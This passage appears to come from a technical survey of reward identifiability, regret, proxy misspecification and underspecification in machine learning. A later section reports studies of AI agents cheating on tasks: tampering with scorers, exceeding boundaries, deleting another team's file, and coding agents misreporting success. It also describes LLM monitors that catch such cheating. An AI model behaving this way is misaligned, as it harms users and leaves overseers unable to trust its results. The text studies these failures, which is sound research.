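Sometimes neither of two sources contains all the information in the other. If action 1 is best, for example, knowing that doesn't determine how actions 2 and 3 compare, and knowing how those two compare doesn't determine which action is best. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either one alone. In this example, knowing the best action leaves a third of the cube, knowing how actions 2 and 3 compare leaves half, and knowing both leaves a sixth.

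They also worked out what several common data sources leave undetermined about a reward function in a fixed environment, given unlimited data. The table covers two possible changes to a reward function, potential shaping and multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

| Feedback | Can it reveal potential shaping? | Can it reveal the scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior of an optimal expert | No | No |
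| Behavior of an expert with a known degree of randomness | No | Yes |
| Exact total reward of complete runs | Only if Φ is nonzero at some starting state | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Only if Φ differs between starting states | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | Yes | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of runs | Usually | No |

Comparing parts of runs helps because the changes no longer cancel. The robot's original reward function assigns 10 to the drive from the bridge to the door and 0 to the drive from the depot to the bridge. The shaped one assigns them 0 and 9, which reverses their ranking. A person can therefore tell the functions apart by comparing the two drives, but not by comparing only complete deliveries.

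Noisy comparisons can reveal more than error-free ones. The noise in the table follows the same exponential formula as the expert's choices, so people make more mistakes when two options are closer in value. If they prefer action 1 to action 2 in 78% of comparisons, the odds are 3.5 to 1 and the difference in value is again ln 3.5. Someone who never made mistakes would choose action 1 every time, however large or small the difference. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having enough data to measure every percentage. Real judgments are unlikely to follow the formula perfectly.

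### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

A system doesn't need the exact reward function if every function in the feasible set leads it to do the same thing. Skalse and colleagues apply their ordering here by treating the intended use as another function of the reward. If the data source is no more ambiguous than the use, the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect the result.

Suppose a system has learned only that action 1 is best, action 2 is second and action 3 is worst. It can choose between the three actions, but it can't tell whether action 2 is better than a coin toss between actions 1 and 3. The toss is better if r₁ − r₂ is larger than r₂ − r₃, which is true in exactly half of the region of the cube that fits the ranking. That region is a sixth of the cube.

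The toss is better whatever the value of β, because the expert's percentages make the first difference about 1.8 times the second. But the percentages alone don't show whether getting action 1 instead of action 2 is worth a fee that lowers the reward by 1. If β = 1, action 1 is better by 1.25, so the fee is worth paying. If β = 2, action 1 is better by only 0.63, so the fee isn't worth paying.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that most sources of feedback leave only harmless ambiguity when the goal is to find optimal behavior in the environment the feedback came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because the environment may involve chance, as in the coin toss. Lazzati and Metelli object that classifying ambiguity as harmless or harmful doesn't show how large the harm could be, so they measure the worst loss that the feasible set allows.

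### Watching experts in other environments

Observing behavior in a second environment can distinguish reward functions that a single environment cannot. Suppose another courier has the same reward function as the delivery robot but is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.4. Under the original rewards, the route over the bridge is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to this courier, so it uses the locker. Under the second set of rewards, reaching the bridge still gives an immediate reward of 9, so the courier drives there. Observing the courier's choice therefore rules out one of the two functions.

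Amin and Singh asked how many environments an experimenter would need, with complete freedom to design them. In their setting, the reward depends only on the agent's location, and the agent always behaves optimally. The method has two stages:

1. Put the locations in pairs and let the agent choose between staying and moving to the other member of the pair. One environment can test every pair at once, so each environment halves the candidates for the best location. The same procedure finds the worst location.
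2. At every other location, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble between the best location and the worst. If the agent takes the gamble, make it less attractive in the next environment, and if the agent stays, make it more attractive. Halving the range each time soon finds the odds at which the two options are equally good.

With 100 locations, about 20 environments are enough to place every reward within 1% of the range between the worst and the best. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of locations and the accuracy required. An additive constant and a scale factor remain undetermined, but Amin and Singh regard these as a choice of units because they don't change how an optimal agent behaves.

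A real experimenter usually has less control. Amin and Singh simulated an agent in a grid of 100 squares where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Even the best of 100 random mazes, used alone, gave a reward estimate that was off by more than 5 on some square. An agent that walks straight to the best square reveals little about a smaller reward on the way.

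They therefore tried choosing each maze by how much of the feasible set's volume it was sure to remove. They prove that this rule removes almost as much volume as the best possible plan, using only a logarithmic factor more mazes. The volume depends on which reward functions the experimenter considers likely beforehand.

If experts choose with probabilities that follow the exponential formula, observing them in two environments is often enough to determine the reward function up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues note that each expert's behavior leaves one unknown number per state, but a shared reward function gives an equation for every combination of state and action. With 100 states and four actions, two experts give 400 equations for 200 unknowns, which is enough unless too many of the equations are redundant.

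Rolland and colleagues turned this into a computational test that can be run before anyone observes an expert. It counts the independent equations. For n states, the reward function is determined up to a constant exactly when there are 2n − 1 of them. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the count was always 35, as required. A small difference between the environments can be enough, as in a 100-square grid where a random step replaced the intended one 40% of the time for one expert and 20% of the time for the other. But if the equations are almost dependent, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the rewards.

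Demonstrations from any number of experts can't fully determine the reward function if part of the environment changes by itself, such as the weather or the stock market. Nobody can make it rain, so a bonus for every rainy day doesn't affect anyone's choices, and their behavior can't reveal whether the bonus exists.

This ambiguity is often harmless, for the same reason. Rolland and colleagues added wind to the grid that pushed the agent one extra step in a random direction. Observing four experts under different wind patterns did not fully determine the rewards, and observing more experts added no information. Yet a system trained on the estimated rewards behaved optimally under a new wind pattern.

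Their second example was a model of a firm that invests while its productivity varies at random. Two experts supplied only 552 of the 799 independent equations required, but every reward function that fit both experts also led to optimal behavior in a third environment where productivity varied much more. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's output, capital and investment, two experts were enough to determine it exactly.

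Skalse and colleagues were more pessimistic about new environments because they allowed the reward to depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for A and 0 for B average 5, and so do rewards of 1,000 and −990, so an expert would behave the same way under either pair. If B happens 90% of the time in a new environment, the averages become 1 and −791. Skalse and colleagues prove that after a change like this, the feedback no longer constrains the average reward of the affected actions at all. This holds for demonstrations by both optimal and noisy experts. Rolland and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action.

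### Preferences or mistakes?

All of these methods assume some rule that connects the expert's reward function to the expert's behavior, but for people this rule is usually unknown. In an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, even though the digits were irrelevant. This looks like a bias, but a preference for paying prices close to that number would also explain it.

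Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study inferring the rule and the reward function together. They call the rule a *planner*, a function that takes in a reward function and produces behavior. Any reward function fits any behavior when combined with a suitable planner, so for the expert who always picks action 1, the whole cube is feasible again. Watching the expert in more environments doesn't help, because for any reward function, some planner produces the behavior there too.

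One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and consider three odd pairs:

- a planner that produces the observed behavior whatever the reward function is, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person in fact does;
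- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing whatever the person does.

Given a program for any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward function produces the person's behavior. A few more lines of code turn that behavior into any of the three odd pairs. In any reasonable programming language, the odd pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest pair that fits.

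The same argument applies to a person's true planner and reward function. If we reverse the sign of every reward and the planner first reverses them back, the behavior is identical and the program's length changes only slightly. But a system that maximized the new reward function would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would judge reasonable is considerably longer than the odd ones, but this is only a conjecture. A reasonable pair has to specify how far the person falls short of their own goals in each situation, whereas in the odd pairs this shortfall is the same everywhere. Human biases vary a great deal, so specifying them should make the pair longer. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's preferences from their behavior, without success.

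Critics reply that a very complex pair can still be the shortest way to generate complex behavior. If people act by planning toward goals, a description of those plans and goals might be the most compact one. The critics also think the argument proves too much, because simplicity seems to help physicists avoid theories such as a single law that lists every event in the history of the universe.

The comparison with physics is limited because a new experiment can often separate two physical theories, but two pairs that match a person's behavior in every situation will always make the same predictions about that person. They differ only in what they imply someone should do to help. The reversed pair is also a problem even if the conjecture is false, because its length differs from the true pair's by only a few symbols, and the choice of programming language can decide which is shorter.

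People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from behavior alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and think a few simple ones might be enough. For example, assuming that people get what they want more often than chance would rule out the fully reversed pair, but not a pair that reverses only a person's preferences about food.

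*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews attempts to build better planners. Some researchers add known features of human behavior, such as a dislike of risk or a particular impatience about the near future. Chan and others (2021) found that a wrong planner can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, and that the errors shrink as the planner becomes more accurate. Shah and others (2019) tried to learn the planner and the reward function from data in separate steps, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

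## How bad can a behavior be and still meet the specification?

A system that learns from feedback usually has to act while more than one reward function is still feasible. *Regret* measures how much value it can lose by acting on the wrong one, which the volume of the feasible set doesn't show. Regret is the value of the best available behavior minus the value of the chosen one, both judged by the true reward.

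Lazzati and Metelli suppose that the system makes its choice and the true reward then turns out to be the worst possible one for that choice. The *uninformativeness* of some feedback for a particular use is the loss that remains even if the system chooses as well as it can:

uninformativeness = smallest, over the possible choices, of the largest loss over all feasible rewards.

The loss depends on what the system has to do. It is regret when the system chooses a behavior, and estimation error when the system estimates how much someone prefers one option to another.

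### The three actions again

Suppose the three actions have rewards between 0 and 1, and the only feedback is that action 1 is best. While action 1 is available, the uninformativeness is 0, because picking it has no regret under any feasible reward function. If someone removes action 1, the system has to choose between actions 2 and 3. Either choice could have a regret of 1, because its reward could be 0 while the other action's reward is 1. If the system picks action 2 with probability q, its worst-case expected regret is the larger of q and 1 − q. This is smallest when q = 0.5, so the uninformativeness is 0.5.

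| Feedback | Choice to make | Uninformativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 is best | Any of the three actions | 0 |
| Action 1 is best | Action 2 or 3 | 0.5 |
| Action 1 is best, and r₁ is at least 0.79 | Action 2 or 3 | 0.5 |
| Action 1 is best, then 2, then 3 | Action 2 or 3 | 0 |
| Action 1 is best, then 2, then 3 | Action 2, or a coin toss between 1 and 3 | 0.25 |

The third and fourth rows each add one fact to "action 1 is best", and each fact halves the feasible volume, but only the ranking of actions 2 and 3 reduces the possible loss. In the last row, the coin toss could be up to 0.5 better or worse than action 2, and choosing between them at random halves the risk.

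Most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback and treat it as the true one, which can double the worst-case loss. In Lazzati and Metelli's demonstration, a simulated user called Alice assigns values to three kinds of object on a road. The task is to estimate how much more Alice values always steering right than always steering left. After six pieces of feedback, the answer could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02 (the true answer was 0.39). The midpoint, 0.20, is off by at most 0.82, half the width of that range. An estimate from an arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback could be off by the full width, 1.64.

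The alarm's worst loss covered the case where the builder picks the most harmful compliant behavior. Uninformativeness is instead defined for someone who picks the behavior to limit the damage. A training process that only maximizes the reward it receives does not select behaviors to limit the damage.

### Leaving something out

A reward function often covers only part of what its designer cares about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modeled a robot that optimizes such a function. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The robot maximizes a *proxy*, an objective that depends on only some of the attributes.

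Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none of the four can fall below 0. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

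| Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy and the total rise together through the second row. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the total falls, and the designer ends up worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges to a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

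The loss in the table is small only because diversity and well-being can't fall below 0. Under the main theorem's conditions, optimization leads to a loss at least as large as any given amount if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy and every optimization algorithm. The main condition is, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this, because extra revenue then adds less and less value for the resources it uses. If giving up a unit of diversity always yielded an equally valuable unit of revenue, omitting diversity might do no harm.

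One remedy is to stop the robot from changing the omitted attributes, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, however, this would leave nothing to gain, because revenue and engagement are already as high as the remaining resources allow when diversity and well-being are held at 7. Holding attributes constant is also hard when nobody has listed them.

Another remedy is for the person to update the proxy regularly. The best proxy at any moment consists of the attributes that add the most value per unit of resources. At the start these are revenue and engagement. In the table, they stop being the best choice when all four attributes reach 5, and the person should switch the robot off at that point. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't interfere with the updates.

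Combining the two remedies can produce the best outcome. The robot trades the attribute that adds the most value per unit of resources against the one that adds the least, and leaves the others unchanged. In the example, trading revenue against diversity brings both to 5. Trading engagement against well-being then brings those two to 5 as well, and the total reaches its maximum of 20.

### Proxies that are safe to improve

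For some proxies, raising the proxy reward might never lower the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *hackable* if it and the true reward rank some pair of behaviors in opposite orders, and *unhackable* if there is no such pair. A pair tied in either ranking doesn't count.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although it ignores the kitchen. The kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms, so at worst the robot cleans one room instead of an equally good one.

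This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic with probability 1/2 and does nothing else. The proxy values this behavior at 0.5 and cleaning only the kitchen at 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If the true reward distinguishes between behaviors at all, and the robot can choose any probabilities for its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every behavior exactly as the true reward does or rates all behaviors equally. Each behavior can be described as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. A reward function ranks these points by how far they lie in some direction. If the proxy's direction differs even slightly from the true reward's, some small change in behavior raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

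Restricting the robot to behaviors that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help, because it can still change its behavior in small steps. But if the robot can only choose from a finite list of behaviors, and at least two of them differ in how often they take some action, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true ranking.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this standard is far too strict and proposes comparing the system with a reference behavior instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the reference behavior, and it is hackable if optimizing it earns less true reward than the reference behavior does. A proxy can therefore rank many pairs of behaviors incorrectly and still be safe under this definition.

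Skalse, Howe and colleagues agree that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a dishwashing reward as hackable if a robot could solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, although no robot is likely to discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes. They suggest ignoring pairs of policies whose true values are close, or weighting pairs by how likely the optimizer is to encounter them.

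### Measuring how wrong a reward function is

Two hackable proxies can differ greatly in how much harm they could cause. Comparing their reward values with the true ones is a poor way to measure this potential harm. Doubling every reward changes the values but not the ranking of behaviors. If all the rewards are very small, reversing their signs reverses the ranking while barely changing the values.

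Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, compare reward functions in three steps:

1. Remove differences that can't affect the ranking of behaviors in the given environment, such as potential shaping.
2. Divide each function by its overall size, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves this distance, so that 0 means the same ranking of all behaviors and 1 means the opposite ranking.

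For a single choice among three actions, the first step can be to subtract the average reward from each reward. The reward functions (1, 0.99, 0) and (1, 0.01, 0) rank the actions in the same order, but the distance between them is 0.49. A system that optimizes the first function would give up a 98% chance of action 1 to get action 2 for certain, which is a terrible trade if the second function is true. The functions (1, 0.01, 0) and (1, 0, 0.01) disagree about whether action 2 is better than action 3, but the distance between them is only 0.009 because neither action is worth much.

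| True reward | Trusted reward | Distance | Most true value the system can lose without the trusted reward falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.01, 0) | (1, 0.99, 0) | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| (1, 0.01, 0) | (1, 0, 0.01) | 0.009 | 0.02 |

The last two columns agree because STARC distances bound worst-case regret from above and below, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove. A small distance guarantees that no optimization of the trusted reward can do much harm, and a large distance means that some optimization could. They also prove that any other distance with both properties must agree with theirs up to constant factors. EPIC, an earlier measure, is more portable because it doesn't depend on the environment, but it gives neither bound.

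Computing a STARC distance requires the true reward function, so the distance is mainly useful in theory and in experiments where researchers wrote the true reward themselves. Otherwise, developers usually test a learned reward function on examples that people have rated. A low average error on such a test doesn't guarantee low regret.

Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers. A reward model rates 999 of them correctly, at values from 0 to 0.9, but rates the last one 1 although it is worth 0. If the test includes each answer equally often, the average error is only 0.001. But a system that picks the highest-rated answer will always pick the worthless one, with a regret of 0.9.

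The regret can't exceed the sum of the errors on the best answer and on the chosen one. If every answer has a probability of at least p in the test and the average error is ε, then

regret ≤ ε / p.

Here the bound is 0.001 / 0.001 = 1. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.01, the average error would have to be 0.00001 or less. A language model can write far more answers than any test could contain, so p is practically zero and the bound gives no protection. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also point out that a good result on any test set applies only to data like the test data, and that optimizing the reward changes the data.

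### Optimizers as searches

A strong optimizer moves toward whatever scores well, including behaviors that shouldn't, so it can find faults in a specification without looking for them. Finding such a behavior proves that the specification is too weak, as a certificate of weakness does for a formal contract.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues recall two well-known cases. In 2016, Clark and Amodei described a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. In 2002, Bird and Layzell described an automated design process meant to evolve an oscillating circuit. The circuit it found picked up radio signals from the oscillators in nearby computers instead of producing its own.

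Good results early in training don't rule out such an outcome. In some experiments, the true reward rose along with the proxy and then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. In 2022, Pan and others wrote plausible proxies for nine settings, and optimizing those proxies led to reward hacking in five.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios that the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rates for 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes interfering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats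 its purpose. For example, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using. The task mentioned the space but omitted the objective of preserving the other team's work.

The models all faced the same scenarios, so the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% comes from the models and can't show how much the scenarios leave open. A single confirmed cheat shows that a scenario's scoring accepts an unwanted behavior, and the scoring has the same flaw when a model that cheats less is tested.

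Measuring how much the specification matters requires changing it while keeping the models the same. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with the ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. However, four models cheated more under stricter instructions. Cheating also made the models look much more capable, since with the ordinary instructions they passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly.

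An agent's earlier experience also affects whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. On a new problem, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

| Study | Kept the same | Changed | Cheating rates |
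|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | 25 scenarios | Model | 0.8% to 62.8% |
| Kouremetis | 22 models and 23 tasks | Instructions | 33.0% with ordinary instructions, 8.5% with the strictest |
| Vaid | New problem with an empty record | What the agents had seen before | 32% after an empty record, 70% after an accepted cheat |

A cheating rate therefore depends on the model as well as the specification, as does the share of test-passing patches that are wrong. It also depends on the model's circumstances. The rate counts a harmless shortcut and a serious violation equally, so it doesn't measure loss. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays constant.

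### Are worst cases too unlikely to matter?

One objection is that the worst compliant behavior may be one that no real system would choose. Rates in ordinary use give this some support. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. That is far below the highest rates on Gray Swan's test, though it is still roughly 170 sessions.

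But optimization can make an unlikely behavior likely. In the example with 1,000 answers, a system that picks an answer at random gets the overrated one 0.1% of the time. If it instead draws 1,000 answers at random and keeps the highest-rated one, it gets the overrated answer 63% of the time, and with 10,000 draws it almost always does. The reward model is the same in each case, so the probability of the worst case depends on how many answers the system draws.

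Limiting the search is therefore one way to reduce the risk, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers that study it. One method, the quantilizer, picks at random from the highest-rated options instead of always taking the top one. If it picks from the 100 highest-rated of the 1,000 answers, it chooses the overrated one only 1% of the time, but it also passes over the best answer most of the time.

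The average loss is a better guide than the worst case if one knows how likely each possibility is. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because their feedback shows only which reward functions are possible, not how likely each one is. Someone with good reasons to think that action 2 is usually better than action 3 should use those reasons instead of tossing a coin.

### When a search finds nothing

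Finding an unwanted behavior shows that the specification allows it, but failing to find one may mean only that the search was too narrow. If 300 independent runs contain no cheating, the true rate could still be 1%, because a model that cheats at that rate would show no cheating in 300 runs about 5% of the time. The runs also cover only the kinds of task in the test. Measured rates are imprecise even for models that do cheat. Gray Swan's figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

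Detection can also miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of cheating that its review tool found, but warns that the tool may have missed others. AISI used a language model to review whole transcripts and treats the rates it found as lower bounds. It also ran this monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how many it misses. If a monitor catches 80% of known cases and raises no false alarms, a detected rate of 8% suggests a true rate of about 10%, provided the unknown cases are no harder to spot than the known ones.

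For some specifications, a computation can replace the search. The alarm has only 256 behaviors, so one can check them all. In Lazzati and Metelli's road example, the feasible rewards form a convex set, so there are no separate regions where a worse case could be missed. Their algorithm finds the largest and smallest possible answers to any desired accuracy, given enough data. The result depends on the true reward being in the feasible set, so a wrong assumption about the user can invalidate the guarantee.

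### Guarding against the worst without doing nothing

Planning for the worst case can lead to excessive caution. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot required only to improve its proxy could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in revenue. Switching the robot off immediately then has the best worst case, but it gains nothing. They call this result unsatisfying and instead assume that the robot doesn't waste resources. For example, it may lower diversity only if it uses the freed resources for revenue or engagement. The guarantees for updating the proxy depend on this assumption, which is much weaker than assuming that the robot shares the person's goals.

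Judging choices by regret instead of by their lowest possible value also reduces the caution, because regret counts missed opportunities. Suppose action 1 is gone and the system has a third option, doing nothing, which is always worth 0.4. A coin toss between actions 2 and 3 could be worth 0, so a system that maximizes its guaranteed value does nothing. But if one of the actions is worth 1, doing nothing has a regret of 0.6. The coin toss never has an expected regret above 0.5, so a system that minimizes its worst regret tosses the coin.

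Neither rule is very attractive when so much is at stake, and Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more feedback in such cases if possible. Before anyone asks a question, the uninformativeness shows how much the answer would help. In this example, learning which of actions 2 and 3 is better would cut the worst regret only from 0.5 to 0.4 if the system then picks the better action, because both could still be worth nothing. Learning whether that action is also better than doing nothing would cut it to 0.

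## How differently do models behave after passing the same training and tests?

Developers of an image classifier choose training data, a type of model and a training method, then test the result on *held-out* data, which resembles the training data but is new to the model. They rarely write a contract or a reward function, but we can treat the whole pipeline as a specification. Its compliant set is all the models of the chosen type that do well enough on the training data and the test.

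D'Amour and Heller (2021) point out in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* that a pipeline can enforce fewer requirements than its developers intend. For example, a hospital may need a model that works with next year's cameras, but testing it only on images from this year's cameras doesn't check that.

### Changing only the random seed

Training a neural network involves chance. A number called the *random seed* sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Developers usually have no reason to prefer one seed to another, so if a new seed changes how the model behaves, the pipeline doesn't determine that behavior.

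D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested pipelines this way in several fields. For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, changing only the seed. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The researchers then ran *stress tests* with photographs distorted in ways that people handle easily. On pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to about 20%, and the standard deviation rose to more than 2 points. Each test has 50,000 photographs, so sampling error would explain only about 0.2 points of that standard deviation.

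A copy's accuracy on one kind of distortion was a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. More training data didn't solve the problem. A similar pattern appeared in 30 larger models that shared the same initial training on 300 million images and differed only in the final stage.

For language, they trained 100 models based on BERT, a language model from 2018. Some seeds produced models that relied more on links between gender and occupation, for example when working out whom a pronoun refers to. McCoy, Min and Linzen had found an even larger effect in 2019. They trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. But the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

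In two medical pipelines, ordinary test scores did not reveal differences between seeds. Models that detect eye disease varied more between seeds on a camera type missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. Models that recognize skin conditions had stable overall accuracy, but their accuracy for particular skin types depended on the seed.

Seed variation also makes it harder to show that one method beats another, even on the ordinary test. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) studied this problem in medical imaging in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*. Suppose each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds. The difference between single runs of the two methods then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, however large the test set is. With no other evidence, a lead of 1 point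 leaves a 24% chance that the other method is better on average. The lead would have to be 2.3 points to reduce this chance to 5%.

Real test sets add sampling error, and in Sanchez and colleagues' simulations the lead had to be more than 3 points. With fewer than 300 test cases, even a 6-point lead in classification accuracy wasn't enough. Their figure of 1 point came from earlier studies with at most a few hundred test cases, where the variation ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points. The variation is probably smaller on larger datasets, and researchers can also reduce it by averaging over seeds. With ten runs of each method, the 1.4 points fall to 0.45.

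### Conflicts between near-best models

Retraining with new seeds only produces models that the training method tends to find. To measure everything the data and the test leave open, we need the *Rashomon set*, which contains all the models in a class whose error is within a small tolerance of the best. The *Rashomon ratio* is this set's share of the whole class. *A 6 or a 9?* (Zuin and Veloso, 2025) explains that this is a ratio of counts for a finite class and a ratio of volumes, under some chosen measure, for a continuous class. We can estimate it in both cases by drawing models at random from the class and checking what fraction fall within the tolerance.

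A large Rashomon set is harmless if all its members make the same predictions. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, therefore measure conflicts with the model that the developers plan to use:

- *Ambiguity* is the share of cases for which at least one near-best model changes the prediction.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that any single near-best model changes.

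Their example has the same structure as a staircase light with two switches, which is on when exactly one switch is up. Suppose we have 100 observations of the light, 25 for each combination of switch positions, and want a linear model to predict whether it is on. Like the perceptron in the alarm example, the model adds up one number for each switch that is up. It predicts "on" if the sum is above a threshold, which, unlike the perceptron's, need not be zero.

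No linear model gets all four positions right. If a model predicts "off" when neither switch is up, its threshold is at least zero. If it also predicts "on" for each switch alone, both switches' numbers are above the threshold, so their sum is too, and the model wrongly predicts "on" when both are up. Four linear models get three positions right, which is the most possible.

| Switches up | Light | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
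|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | off | off | off | off | on (wrong) |
| First only | on | on | off (wrong) | on | on |
| Second only | on | on | on | off (wrong) | on |
| Both | off | on (wrong) | off | off | off |

Suppose the developers plan to use model A. Replacing it with any of the other models changes 50 predictions, so the discrepancy is 50%. But each observation gets a different prediction from at least one of the others, so the ambiguity is 100%. Linear models can produce 14 of the 16 possible behaviors here, so the Rashomon ratio is 4/14, or 29%, if we count behaviors and allow no extra error.

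Two models can disagree about a case only if at least one of them is wrong. Marx and colleagues use this to prove that discrepancy is at most twice the planned model's error rate plus the tolerance. In the example, this limit is 2 × 25% + 0 = 50%, and the models reach it. Ambiguity has no such limit. If 100 models are each wrong about a different one of 100 cases, each has an error rate of 1% and the discrepancy is 2%, but the ambiguity is 100%.

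The limit also helps explain D'Amour and colleagues' results. High accuracy on the ordinary test restricts how much models can disagree on similar data, but not on other kinds of data.

Marx and colleagues computed both measures exactly for linear models that predict whether people will be arrested again. For each person, they searched for the most accurate model that reversed that person's prediction. If its error was within the tolerance, the person counted toward the ambiguity. On COMPAS, a well-known dataset of this kind, the best model got 32.7% of the training predictions wrong. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, the ambiguity was 44% and the discrepancy was 17%.

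Across eight datasets, the ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. It could also differ between groups. In the data on arrests for violent crime, it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. Adding a second criterion didn't necessarily settle which model to use. When the researchers searched the near-best COMPAS models for the smallest difference in accuracy between racial groups, 102 models were within 1% of the best.

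One weakness of ambiguity is that it counts a person even if only one near-best model in a million would change their prediction. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose also measuring how much the models' predictions conflict for each person. They argue that the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific people as well as overall, and that people who use these systems should know when similar models would have decided a case differently.

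### Listing every near-best decision tree

Researchers can list the whole Rashomon set for some kinds of model. A decision tree uses a series of yes/no questions, and each path through them ends at a leaf, which gives a prediction. With 20 possible questions and at most four on a path, there are about 8.4 × 10^18 trees, far too many to check one at a time.

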